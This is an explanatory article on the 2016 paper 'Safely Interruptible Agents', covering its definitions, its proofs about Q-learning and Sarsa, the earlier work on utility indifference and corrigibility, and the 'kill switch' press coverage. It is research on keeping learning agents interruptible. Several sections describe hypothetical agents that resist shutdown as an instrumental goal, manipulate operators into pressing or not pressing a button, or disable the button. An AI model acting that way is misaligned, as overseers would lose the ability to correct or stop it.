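# Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper "Safely Interruptible Agents" and its press reception

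## The problem of interrupting a learning agent, and the work before 2016

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 machine learning paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is about how a person can repeatedly stop a learning program without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, and they prove that some standard learning algorithms have this property. The problem arises from the way such programs learn, and is narrower than newspapers suggested when they reported the work as Google's "kill switch" for AI.

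### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. The reward is a number that designers attach to outcomes they like, such as a sorted box or a won game, and the agent receives it step by step as it acts. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action in each situation. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. What happens next in an MDP depends only on the current state and action.

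Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent weighs them using a discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. If its Q-values are accurate, the agent doesn't need to plan any further and can take the action with the highest one. The agent learns by using experience to correct its Q-values a little at each step.

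Algorithms differ in which policy their Q-values describe. An on-policy learner estimates the value of the policy it is following, including its mistakes and experiments. An off-policy learner estimates the value of another policy, usually the best one, while behaving differently. If a driving instructor grabbed the wheel at every roundabout, an on-policy student would come to rate roundabouts by how those crossings turn out with the instructor steering. An off-policy student would rate them by how a crossing would go if she drove it as well as she could. The 2016 paper studies Q-learning, a well-known off-policy algorithm, and Sarsa, a well-known on-policy one.

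### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong introduce the problem with the example of a warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1, which is higher because carrying is more important. It rains half the time. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person hurries out, shuts it down and carries it indoors, and the robot earns nothing for the trip. Trips outside therefore earn an average of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

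The designers ranked the two jobs correctly, and the person was right to rescue the robot. But the robot cannot distinguish a rescue from any other fact about the outdoors, so the rescues become part of the task it is learning. A robot that sorts too many boxes does little harm, but Orseau and Armstrong worry about an agent that finds it can protect its rewards by disabling the button.

The arithmetic works only if one trip is compared with one sorting job. In the paper's diagram, a trip takes two steps, going outside for a reward of 0 and then carrying the box in. Even a dry trip therefore averages 0.5 per time step, against 0.6 for sorting, so a robot with the printed rewards would stay indoors even if it never rained. Discounting doesn't change this, because two rounds of sorting bring 0.6 + 0.6γ and a dry trip brings only γ, which is less for every permitted value of γ. A carrying reward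 of 1.5 would fix the example for any γ above two-thirds. The error affects only the illustration, since the paper's proofs use other constructions.

### Why deleting the interrupted episodes fails

In a press release from the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), Armstrong warned that naive remedies "change the behaviour of the agent in unfortunate ways". An obvious remedy of this kind is to discard every episode in which someone stepped in, so that the agent never learns from it. A footnote in the paper refers readers to a small numerical example of how this changes the agent's behaviour.

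An agent starts in a state with two actions, a and b. Action b leads to a reward of 1/2 one step later, so its true value is γ/2. Action a leads to a junction, which the agent leaves through one of two exits at random. The good exit gives a reward of 2/3, but the bad exit gives a low enough reward to bring the average down to 1/3. The true value of action a is therefore γ/3, so the agent should choose b.

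Now suppose that a person interrupts the agent whenever it goes through the bad exit, and that the designers delete those episodes to hide the interruptions from the agent. In the remaining episodes, the junction always leads to the good exit, so the agent values the junction at 2/3 and action a at 2γ/3. Because 2γ/3 is greater than γ/2, the agent switches to a, which takes it towards the place where the interruptions happen. Collecting more data won't correct the error, because the designers filter new episodes in the same way. The bias also persists if a few interruptions fail, so that they occur with a fixed probability close to one.

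So an agent can come to avoid interruptions if it learns from them, or to seek them if its designers censor them, and any solution has to prevent both.

### The older worry about off switches

Concern about machines that resist shutdown predates the 2016 paper and came from a different line of reasoning. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a short talk in Memphis on what he called the basic drives of AI systems. His example, in the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot built to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess. A system that picks actions by how well they serve its goal will therefore rate being off very low and act to prevent it, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

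Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this argument. He argued that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any goal. One such aim is staying in existence. Another is keeping the same goals, because an agent is less likely to achieve its current goals if it later stops pursuing them. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust its promises. He repeated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which reached a much larger audience. Gallow later tested the argument using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and found partial support for it, since even randomly chosen desires bias a rational agent towards preserving those desires.

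The chess robot and the warehouse robot fail in different ways. The warehouse robot averages its rewards, and the average happens to be lower outdoors; it has no concept of being off. The chess robot uses a model of the world and can foresee a shutdown it has never experienced, so keeping interruptions out of its training data would not help. Orseau and Armstrong cite both Omohundro and Bostrom, but most of their paper concerns the warehouse robot's kind of failure.

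### Armstrong's utility indifference

Armstrong had been working on the chess kind of problem since at least 2010. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would first neutralize the explosives, the detonator or the person. He proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it has no reason to interfere with them.

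The method adjusts the AI's utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes. Armstrong (2015) described a version in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* in which an off button sends a signal down a wire, and a random event on the wire either blocks the signal or lets it through. Suppose the AI expects 100 units of utility if the signal is blocked and 10 if the signal gets through and shuts it down. The rule subtracts 10 from the utility of every outcome in which the signal gets through and adds 100. Both cases now have an expected utility of 100, so the AI gains nothing by tampering with the signal. The rule computes this correction separately for each possible history up to the random event, so the two values stay equal whatever the AI has done before then. The designers then make a blocked signal extremely unlikely, so the button works in practice.

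This approach was attractive for two reasons. Designers can correct the AI's utility function without understanding it, as long as they can add terms to it. An indifferent AI also keeps accurate beliefs. It knows that the button works but behaves as if it didn't. Others had suggested persuading the AI that nobody would ever press the button, but Armstrong thought that belief hard to specify and was wary of planting falsehoods in a powerful system.

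The same device covers a change of goals. When the AI switches from one utility function to another, it receives what it expected to get under the old one and forfeits what it expects under the new one. Orseau and Armstrong credit these "compensatory rewards" as a first attempt at their own problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later gave an example in which a robot hands out over-18 wristbands at the door of a concert and then serves drinks to whoever wears one. Humans check its decision on one visitor in a hundred, and it loses a point if that decision was wrong. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The robot expects about 0.5 points per visitor if it judges age as well as it can from appearances, but 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it does the latter. A compensatory reward at the change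 of job cancels whatever the robot could gain at the bar from its decisions at the door, so it goes back to judging by age.

Armstrong acknowledged that indifference has limits. An AI indifferent to the button has no reason to protect it and might dismantle it for raw materials. An AI facing a change of goals would also give up anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain under its current goals. If an AI rewrites its own code, the correction could be lost in the process. Armstrong and O'Rourke conceded that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its compensatory term.

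### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, put indifference to a harder test. Three of the four authors, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the fourth was Armstrong himself. Robert Miles had suggested the word. An agent is corrigible, on their account, if it meets at least these conditions:

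1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They rejected adding penalties for deception to an otherwise unchanged agent. Such an agent would still have a reason to search for forms of manipulation that the penalties did not cover, and they considered it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search at all.

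Soares and colleagues studied a simple version of the problem, a shutdown button in a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. If shutting down yields too little utility, the agent will make sacrifices to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If it yields too much, the agent will make sacrifices to get them to press it, and might do something alarming to bring that about. Armstrong's correction removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, works normally otherwise, and will not make even the smallest sacrifice merely to change the odds of a press.

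That last result also creates a problem. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery and could, with slight extra effort, make the machines obey the shutdown button too. It won't make the effort. Any harm that runaway machines would do after the button is pressed lowers the expected value of the shutdown branch, but the correction adds the same amount back. The agent therefore never counts the harm as a loss, and the fourth condition fails.

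A second defect is that the agent arranges its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The agent considers only worlds in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them, so it calculates an expected utility of 10 for building the arm. An agent that can't reach the button might do something destructive instead, so that the programmers would press it.

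Even papers that shared an author disagreed about how serious these problems were. Armstrong wrote in his 2015 paper that a small tweak might resolve them. *Corrigibility* suggested that a different treatment of hypothetical reasoning might solve the coin problem, but it presented the machinery problem as less promising, since that seemed more fundamental to the balancing technique. It concluded that no solution to the shutdown problem yet existed. The machinery example seems to justify this more pessimistic view, because the top-up that makes the agent indifferent to the button also makes it careless about what happens after a press.

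### The authors and their institutions

Orseau came to the subject from the theory of idealised agents. He took his doctorate in 2007 and taught at AgroParisTech in Paris, and he and Mark Ring won two prizes for work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI of broadly human range. MIRI, in Berkeley, interviewed him about that work in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), so he was in touch with the institute before he joined DeepMind. Armstrong held a fellowship at FHI and was also a research associate of MIRI, and he had written *Corrigibility* with MIRI staff. The 2016 paper lists DeepMind, FHI and MIRI as the authors' affiliations and thanks people at all three.

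*Safely Interruptible Agents* took on a smaller task than *Corrigibility* had. Compensatory rewards dealt with the bias from a single interruption, but Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that people could interrupt repeatedly while it was still learning. In its notice of the paper, MIRI distinguished the earlier work, on agents indifferent to changes in their goals, from the new work, on agents indifferent to people overriding their everyday behaviour.

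## What the paper defines and proves

The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper in May 2016, after peer review. Armstrong's earlier method, compensatory rewards, changed the rewards an agent received. In the new scheme, the operator changes the agent's actions and leaves its rewards and observations unchanged.

### Interruptions as a policy

When someone presses the button, a second policy temporarily controls the agent's actions. As Orseau and Armstrong describe it, the agent then seems to have "decided" by itself to stop, or to step back from a cliff. This matters because a learner such as Q-learning uses records of single steps, each containing the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Interruptions change which records the agent collects, but each record still accurately describes what the action taken does in that state.

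The rescue in the warehouse story doesn't fit the paper's framework, because the robot records it as a result of going to fetch a box. To fit, the button would have to make the robot drive itself indoors. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), including Orseau, also note in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments, that the solution relies on overriding the agent's action rather than holding the agent in place.

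An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I looks at the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case it is 1 while someone presses the button and 0 otherwise, but it could also respond to a sensor that detects a cliff.
- The cap θ (theta) limits the probability that the agent yields once someone has pressed the button. It can change from step to step, and the designers make it rise towards 1.
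- The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ is the behaviour forced on the agent, such as standing still.

Together with the agent's own policy π, these make up the interruptible policy, which is the one the agent really follows. After a history h, it takes action a with probability

θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

If someone is pressing the button (I = 1) and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy with probability 0.1. I and θ are parts of the agent's program, not estimates of how often people will press the button.

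### Strong and weak safe interruptibility

The definition concerns the agent's own policy π, which governs its behaviour whenever nobody interrupts it. After the agent has run with interruptions up to time t, the definition compares two futures that start from its situation at that point and contain no further interruptions. In one the agent follows π, and in the other it follows the best possible policy for that environment. Dₜ is the difference in expected discounted reward between the two.

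In the strong form of the property, Dₜ shrinks to zero with probability 1, while in the weak form only its running average, (D₁ + … + Dₜ)/t, has to shrink to zero. Both standards come from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which explains that a weakly optimal agent can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of its time.

A policy is then safely interruptible, strongly or weakly, if for every initiation function and every interruption policy there is some schedule of θ, rising to 1, under which the difference goes to zero in the corresponding sense. This condition is demanding because the agent must still learn the original task when the interruptions are badly timed or malicious.

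The definition is lenient in other respects. It compares the two futures from wherever the agent has ended up, so damage already done doesn't count against the agent. Lattimore and Hutter admitted that their own standards likewise count an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. The definition also doesn't mention resisting the button, and bears on it only indirectly. An agent following a policy that is optimal for a world without interruptions gains nothing by going out of its way to disable a button, and usually loses some reward through the detour. But if the switch for the button happens to lie on the shortest route to the boxes, the agent will drive over it.

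An agent that already has the optimal policy is strongly safely interruptible whatever the value of θ (Theorem 7), because its policy is optimal wherever an interruption leaves it. Designers could therefore finish training an agent, freeze it and then add the button. Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve while an agent is still learning.

### An example with two states

Theorem 8 shows why it is wrong for such an agent to take interruptions into account when maximizing its reward. It uses an environment with two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor γ of 0.5.

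The agent starts in s₁. Action b earns a reward of 0.9 there and leaves the agent in s₁. Action a earns 1 and takes the agent to s₂, where action a again earns 1 but action b earns nothing. Interruptions happen only in s₂, and they force the agent to take b.

Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a. It earns 1 at every step, so it is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now let θ be at least 0.5 and keep the same policy. The first step still earns 1. On the second step, the agent is in s₂ and earns 1 at most half the time, which contributes at most 0.25 after discounting. The later steps would add 0.5 even if each earned 1. The policy is therefore worth at most 1.75.

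Taking b forever in s₁ earns 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. An agent that takes interruptions into account will choose this policy and never return to the state where people can interrupt it. In a world without interruptions, the policy's value is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 below the optimum at every step, so it fails even the weak form of the definition.

### How Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Both algorithms keep a table of Q-values and revise one entry after each step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning makes the revision

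Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₓ Q(s′, x)],

where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and x runs over all the actions available in s′. Sarsa makes the revision

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the agent really takes next. The two rules differ only in the last term, and an interruption can reach the estimate for the previous step only through a′.

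Suppose an agent's Q-values are already correct for the uninterrupted task. In s₁ it values a at 2 and b at 1.9, which is 0.9 now plus half of the 2 it could earn by behaving optimally afterwards. In s₂ it values a at 2 and b at 1. The agent takes a in s₁, arrives in s₂, and someone presses the button.

Q-learning revises its estimate for a in s₁ towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimate stays at 2. The forced step then updates the entry for b in s₂, which correctly records that b earns nothing there. The entry for a in s₂ stays at 2. However often people interrupt the agent, it still ranks a above b in s₁, by 2 to 1.9.

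Sarsa uses the forced action as a′, so it revises the same estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one interruption lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.95, and more interruptions lower it further. As θ approaches 1, the agent takes b almost every time it reaches s₂. At best, b earns nothing there and returns the agent to s₁, where it can collect 1.8 from then on. So s₂ is worth at most 0.9, and taking a in s₁ is worth at most 1.45. Sarsa therefore comes to prefer b in s₁, and the agent avoids s₂, where people interrupt it.

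In general, Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong form (Theorem 14), but Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak form (Theorem 15). Sarsa is designed to learn the value of the policy it follows, and that policy now includes the interruptions.

Safe Sarsa makes one small change to the formula. The program draws a′ afresh from the agent's own policy π, as though nobody had pressed the button, instead of using the action the agent took. In the example it usually draws a, so it revises the estimate towards 2. Exploration occasionally makes it draw b, but these draws die out as exploration fades. By Theorem 17, Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong form. It is still usually classed as on-policy, which is one reason Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, later rejected the idea that the on-policy versus off-policy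 distinction determines which algorithms are safely interruptible.

### What the proofs assume

For these three theorems, Orseau and Armstrong assume an MDP with finitely many states and bounded rewards, in which the agent can reach every state from every other. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its own policy must become greedy in the limit, meaning it eventually almost always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

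The assumption about reaching every state rules out permanent harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the agent can recover from every mistake in environments of this kind. A real robot may not be able to recover from some mistakes, such as driving off a cliff.

The need for endless exploration creates a problem if the robot can disable the button, for example by driving over a switch. "Button disabled" is then another state that the robot has to keep visiting to learn its value. These visits become rarer as exploration fades, but the theorems don't establish when they become rare enough. Safe interruptibility is a guarantee about behavior in the limit, and the robot may well disable the button along the way.

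The assumptions also don't fully match the paper's motivation. Orseau and Armstrong say that the real issue arises when an agent is constantly adapting to a changing environment, but their convergence proofs use a fixed MDP and learning rates that shrink towards zero. An agent tracking a changing environment needs learning rates that stay above zero, so the theorems don't cover it.

### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

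The cap θ is there so that the agent keeps exploring. If θ were 1 from the start in the two-state example, the agent would take b every time it reached s₂ and would never discover that a earns 1 there. If its initial estimate for a in s₂ were 0, even Q-learning would end up valuing a in s₁ at no more than 1.45 and would prefer b, as Sarsa does.

How slowly θ must rise depends on the worst case, in which the operator presses the button at every step. To try a particular action, the agent must escape the interruption (probability 1 − θ), be exploring (probability ε, epsilon), and pick that action from the m available (probability 1/m). The chance on each visit to a state is therefore at least ε(1 − θ)/m. If these chances add up to infinity over all visits, the agent will try the action infinitely often.

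One schedule that achieves this sets ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits so far to the state, and c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The chance on the nth visit is then at least cc′/(mn), so the chances add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. If 1 − θ shrank like 1/n instead, with the same ε, their sum would be finite, and the agent could stop trying the action before it had learned enough. The other schedule depends only on the time step t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, using natural logarithms.

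With c′ = 1, an agent on the time-based schedule still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. Reaching 1% would take e¹⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 3 × 10⁴³.

A commenter called V_V raised this problem beneath the announcement of Orseau and Armstrong's paper on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. V_V wrote that if θ rises too quickly, the agent learns a biased model of the world, and if it rises too slowly, the agent is unsafe. The agent has to ignore some presses to learn what it could have done after them, so nobody can trust the button as a failsafe. V_V was unsure whether this was a technicality or a fundamental problem. In the same thread, Armstrong replied to another commenter's question about θ that they were "working on the theta problem at the moment". He explained that they had defined interruptibility through convergence to optimal behaviour, which requires enough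 exploration and so excludes θ = 1, but they wanted θ to approach 1 so that people could interrupt the agent in practice.

The 7% figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because designers can choose c′. Setting it to 0.01 cuts the share of ignored presses after a million steps to about 0.07%, but makes uninterrupted exploration in those states a hundred times rarer. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues extended the framework to groups of agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They add that such slow schedules guard against an operator who interrupts all the time, and that faster ones may be enough in practice. A frozen agent can also have θ = 1, by Theorem 7.

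For an agent that is still learning, though, V_V's objection seems right. The agent has to ignore presses in the states where operators press the button, and those are likely to be the dangerous ones. For example, a robot at the edge of a cliff must sometimes be free to drive over it if it is to learn the value of every action there.

### A universal agent

Q-learning and Sarsa need an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore asked whether a far more capable agent could also be safely interruptible. They presented their answer as a counterexample to the worry, associated with Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

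The obvious candidate was AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans perfectly on the result. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model of unlimited intelligence. It is unsuitable because safe interruptibility requires optimal behaviour in the limit, and Orseau had earlier proved that AIXI doesn't achieve this. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, explains that AIXI falls short because it eventually judges its current policy good enough and further exploration not worth the reward it expects to lose.

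AIXI's behaviour also depends heavily on its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent expects never to receive any more reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy. It keeps to that policy as long as the policy yields even a little reward, so it never learns that this expectation is wrong. Adding exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it.

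Orseau and Armstrong then considered an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed with exploration built in. The agent has a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one consistent with everything it has seen. At each time t, it also has probability 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps.

Orseau and Armstrong made two changes. The first makes the agent start bursts much more often, with a probability of about 1/(2√t). With the original rate, θ could rise only as fast as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would ignore about 38% of presses after a million steps. With the new rate, θ can rise as fast as 1 − 1/log t, which reduces the share to the 7% given earlier. The second change stops the agent from switching to another environment on its list between bursts. This simplifies the proof, and they expect the result to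 hold without it.

Theorem 18 establishes that the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments. The proof goes roughly as follows. The agent moves down its list as observations rule out wrong environments. No observation contradicts the true environment, so the agent can't move past it and must eventually settle on an entry. Suppose that entry is wrong, and that acting on it loses the agent a significant amount of reward for a significant share of the time. At each of those times, some short sequence of actions would expose the error. A burst will produce that sequence only if it begins at the right moment, goes uninterrupted for long enough and happens to contain the right actions. The probability is tiny each time, but with the chosen rates the probabilities add up to infinity, so such a burst eventually happens and rules out the entry. This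 contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it. The average reward lost to any error that survives must therefore shrink to zero.

Restricting the argument to deterministic environments keeps it simple, because one failed prediction rules out a candidate environment. If the environments involved chance, a surprising observation would only make a candidate less likely.

The proof gives only the weak form because the bursts never end. The agent acts at random during each burst and falls well short of the optimum, so Dₜ keeps jumping up, although its average falls as the bursts become rarer. Lattimore and Hutter had also proved that no agent of the kind they considered could meet the strong standard. Their proof uses an environment in which one action always earns 1/2 and the other always earns 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking the second action many times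 in a row, so it can't tell this environment from another in which a long enough run of that action unlocks a reward of 1 for ever.

That impossibility applies only to agents that don't randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later presented an agent that explores infinitely often, with a probability that falls to zero, and proved it strongly optimal even in environments that involve chance. The proof assumes that the agent's own policy picks every action, so it doesn't establish whether the agent would remain strongly optimal if it were interrupted.

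Theorem 18 is a counterexample to the claim that sufficient intelligence always leads an agent to resist shutdown. The agent in the theorem can learn any deterministic computable environment, but it doesn't resist because it plans as if its own policy will pick every future action. Its designers built in that assumption, though, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it in a capable agent built some other way.

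The agent isn't safe in the everyday sense either. In a general environment some mistakes are permanent, and a random burst could destroy the button for good. The agent would still satisfy the definition, which compares policies only from that point onwards. Cohen and colleagues proved a related result in a 2020 paper about agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. In an environment where no course of action can bring near-maximal reward for ever, such an agent explores so much that it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

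### Questions the authors left open

Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. They singled out policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the total reward and need no table of Q-values. Langlois and Everitt later showed that the simplest of these, which only compare policies by total reward, take interruptions into account because interruptions affect that total. Leike and colleagues likewise classed policy gradient, a widely used policy-search method, as not safely interruptible without modification.

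They also asked whether θ could rise to 1 faster without losing every guarantee of convergence, which is V_V's problem in mathematical form.

Orseau and Armstrong's last question was about scheduled interruptions, such as a one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, or one announced in advance. People would want the agent to accept such an interruption and also prepare for it, for instance by putting down whatever it was carrying. A safely interruptible agent won't prepare, since it learns to act as if no interruption were coming. They thought this case might need a completely different solution.

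## The "kill switch" headlines and the researchers' corrections

MIRI announced the paper on its blog on 1 June 2016, some weeks before Orseau and Armstrong were due to present it at a conference in New York. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) was a sober notice for people who already followed the subject. It described interruptibility as an attempt to formalize "one piece" of corrigibility and reprinted the abstract, which begins by explaining that a human operator may now and then need to "press the big red button".

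### From red button to kill switch

The paper never uses the term "kill switch", and the phrase "big red button" occurs only once, in that abstract. Orseau and Armstrong mention a red button again only when they explain what θ means, and they add that a "digitally signed message" could do the same job.

Business Insider centered its story on the button, and other technology sites picked it up within days. Li's *Google DeepMind has developed a ‘big red button’ to stop AIs* credited Business Insider, and its headline presented a mathematical result as a finished product. The text was more careful. Li correctly reported that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, that some other algorithms need changes, and that it wasn't clear whether the result extends to all of them. On 4 June, Android Authority's *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016) described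 the work as "a kill switch of sorts". The next day, Slashdot's *Google Is Developing an AI Kill Switch* passed on a HotHardware article about a "proverbial kill switch".

The general press began covering the paper on Wednesday 8 June. eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016) mentioned HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, and described "what amounts to a kill switch". BBC News' *Google developing kill switch for AI* used the term without qualification in its headline, although its opening sentence put "kill switch" in quotation marks. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) repeated the BBC's interview with Orseau the same day. The Washington Post followed with a longer article, which the Portland Press Herald reprinted and the NZ Herald published in shortened form.

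### What the researchers told the press

Orseau tried to calm the alarm, telling the BBC that it was "sane to be concerned" about AI but that nothing known at the time gave reason to worry. He said that people should work on safety before problems arose, that no system would ever be foolproof, and that this work was one of the first steps. He also said that the warehouse robot "will be frustrated" when it misses its reward outdoors, a remark the Post repeated. "Frustrated" here is only a figure of speech for a fall in one of the robot's Q-values.

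The BBC also asked Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, about the work. Sharkey, who was not involved in it, welcomed it. He said people must be able to switch a system off instantly, because a reinforcement learning system can always find shortcuts that cut out the operator. He thought it would be even better if a program could notice that it was going wrong and stop itself, but he called that an enormous scientific challenge. As an example of a program going wrong, he cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had begun posting racist and sexist messages that March.

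Sharkey's first wish conflicts with the paper's proofs, which require a learning agent to ignore some button presses. The framework allows for his second wish, since a sensor can trigger an interruption just as a person can, but the paper offers no method for detecting that something has gone wrong.

Armstrong's comments reached the press through Oxford's releases. In the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety*, dated 8 June 2016, he stressed that interruptibility was useful for many current agents. For a short university notice, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, Pickles selected a passage that presents interruption as partly a convenience, a way to use a robot temporarily for a task it never learned.

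The Future of Humanity Institute issued the longest release, with two examples that explain the purpose better than the warehouse example. One is a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. Whenever it strays out of bounds, they shut it down, carry it back to its starting point and restart it. Nobody will do this on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to rely on it. The other is an automated delivery vehicle that its owners don't fully trust and that must not learn to behave differently when someone is watching. Neither example involves a rogue machine. But the rover example has the same flaw as the warehouse one, because someone physically moves the robot, whereas the paper's interruptions work only by changing the agent's own actions.

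The releases also contributed to the confusion. FHI and the Oxford Martin School both said the paper had shown that an ideal agent could be made safely interruptible in any computable environment. The theorem covers only deterministic ones, as the paper's abstract and conclusion state. Armstrong also said that agents naturally avoid changes to their values, and that interruptibility and corrigibility allow such changes. That is the aim of corrigibility, but the 2016 paper is about overriding an agent's actions and has no theorem about changing its values, and MIRI's notice had distinguished between the two.

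### The claims compared with the paper

"Safely Interruptible Agents" consists of a definition, proofs and two small diagrams, and it reports no experiments. It assumes that people already have a button to interrupt an agent and examines what the agent will learn if they keep using it. DeepMind had not announced a kill switch. El Mhamdi and colleagues remarked in their 2017 paper that installing one is no technical challenge, which is a fair reply to most of the headlines.

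TechRadar's *Don't panic* reported that Google was developing safe interruptibility "as part of the DeepMind system" that had recently excelled at Go. DeepMind is a company, and its Go program was AlphaGo. "Safely Interruptible Agents" doesn't mention Go. It analyses Q-learning, Sarsa and an idealised agent that no computer could run. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* made a bigger mistake by describing the button as a way to keep AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule over people. Nothing in the paper limits an agent's intelligence, and its last theorem is interesting precisely because it concerns such a capable agent.

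The Post's article explained the problem well but got the solution backwards. It told readers that researchers were not close to building a doomsday machine, and it retold the warehouse story accurately, including the two rewards, the rain and the robot's retreat indoors. But the NZ Herald's version of the article includes the sentence "The solution is to add a kill switch". The people in the story can already shut the robot down, and the bias comes from their doing so. The robot needs the right learning rule, and if it uses Q-learning, that rule needs no change.

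The fuller version in the Portland Press Herald adds that an ideal switch would stop the robot from remembering the shutdown, and compares the switch to a rag soaked in chloroform. Armstrong had warned against a similar remedy, deleting the interrupted episodes, which can teach an agent to seek interruptions. Q-learning keeps a record of the forced action, but this does no harm because it changes only the estimate for that action.

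Several outlets also used examples that had little to do with interrupting an agent. The BBC's example of an agent learning to override its operator was a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, but nobody was trying to interrupt that program. Orseau and Armstrong mention it to show how hard it is to design a reward, and then turn to what they call "a related but different problem", in which the reward is already correct. The Post cited a biased crime-prediction program, a robot that had crushed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and the chatbot Tay, none of which had learned to avoid being stopped.

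Motherboard's *Google researchers have come up with an AI kill switch* was better than its headline. It connected the paper to corrigibility, explained that an agent that liked interruptions too much might try to provoke them, and described how the operator changes the agent's behaviour instead of its observations. But it stated that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". The paper's definition doesn't guarantee this, since a learning agent must ignore some button presses, and an agent that has accidentally wrecked its button can still meet the definition.

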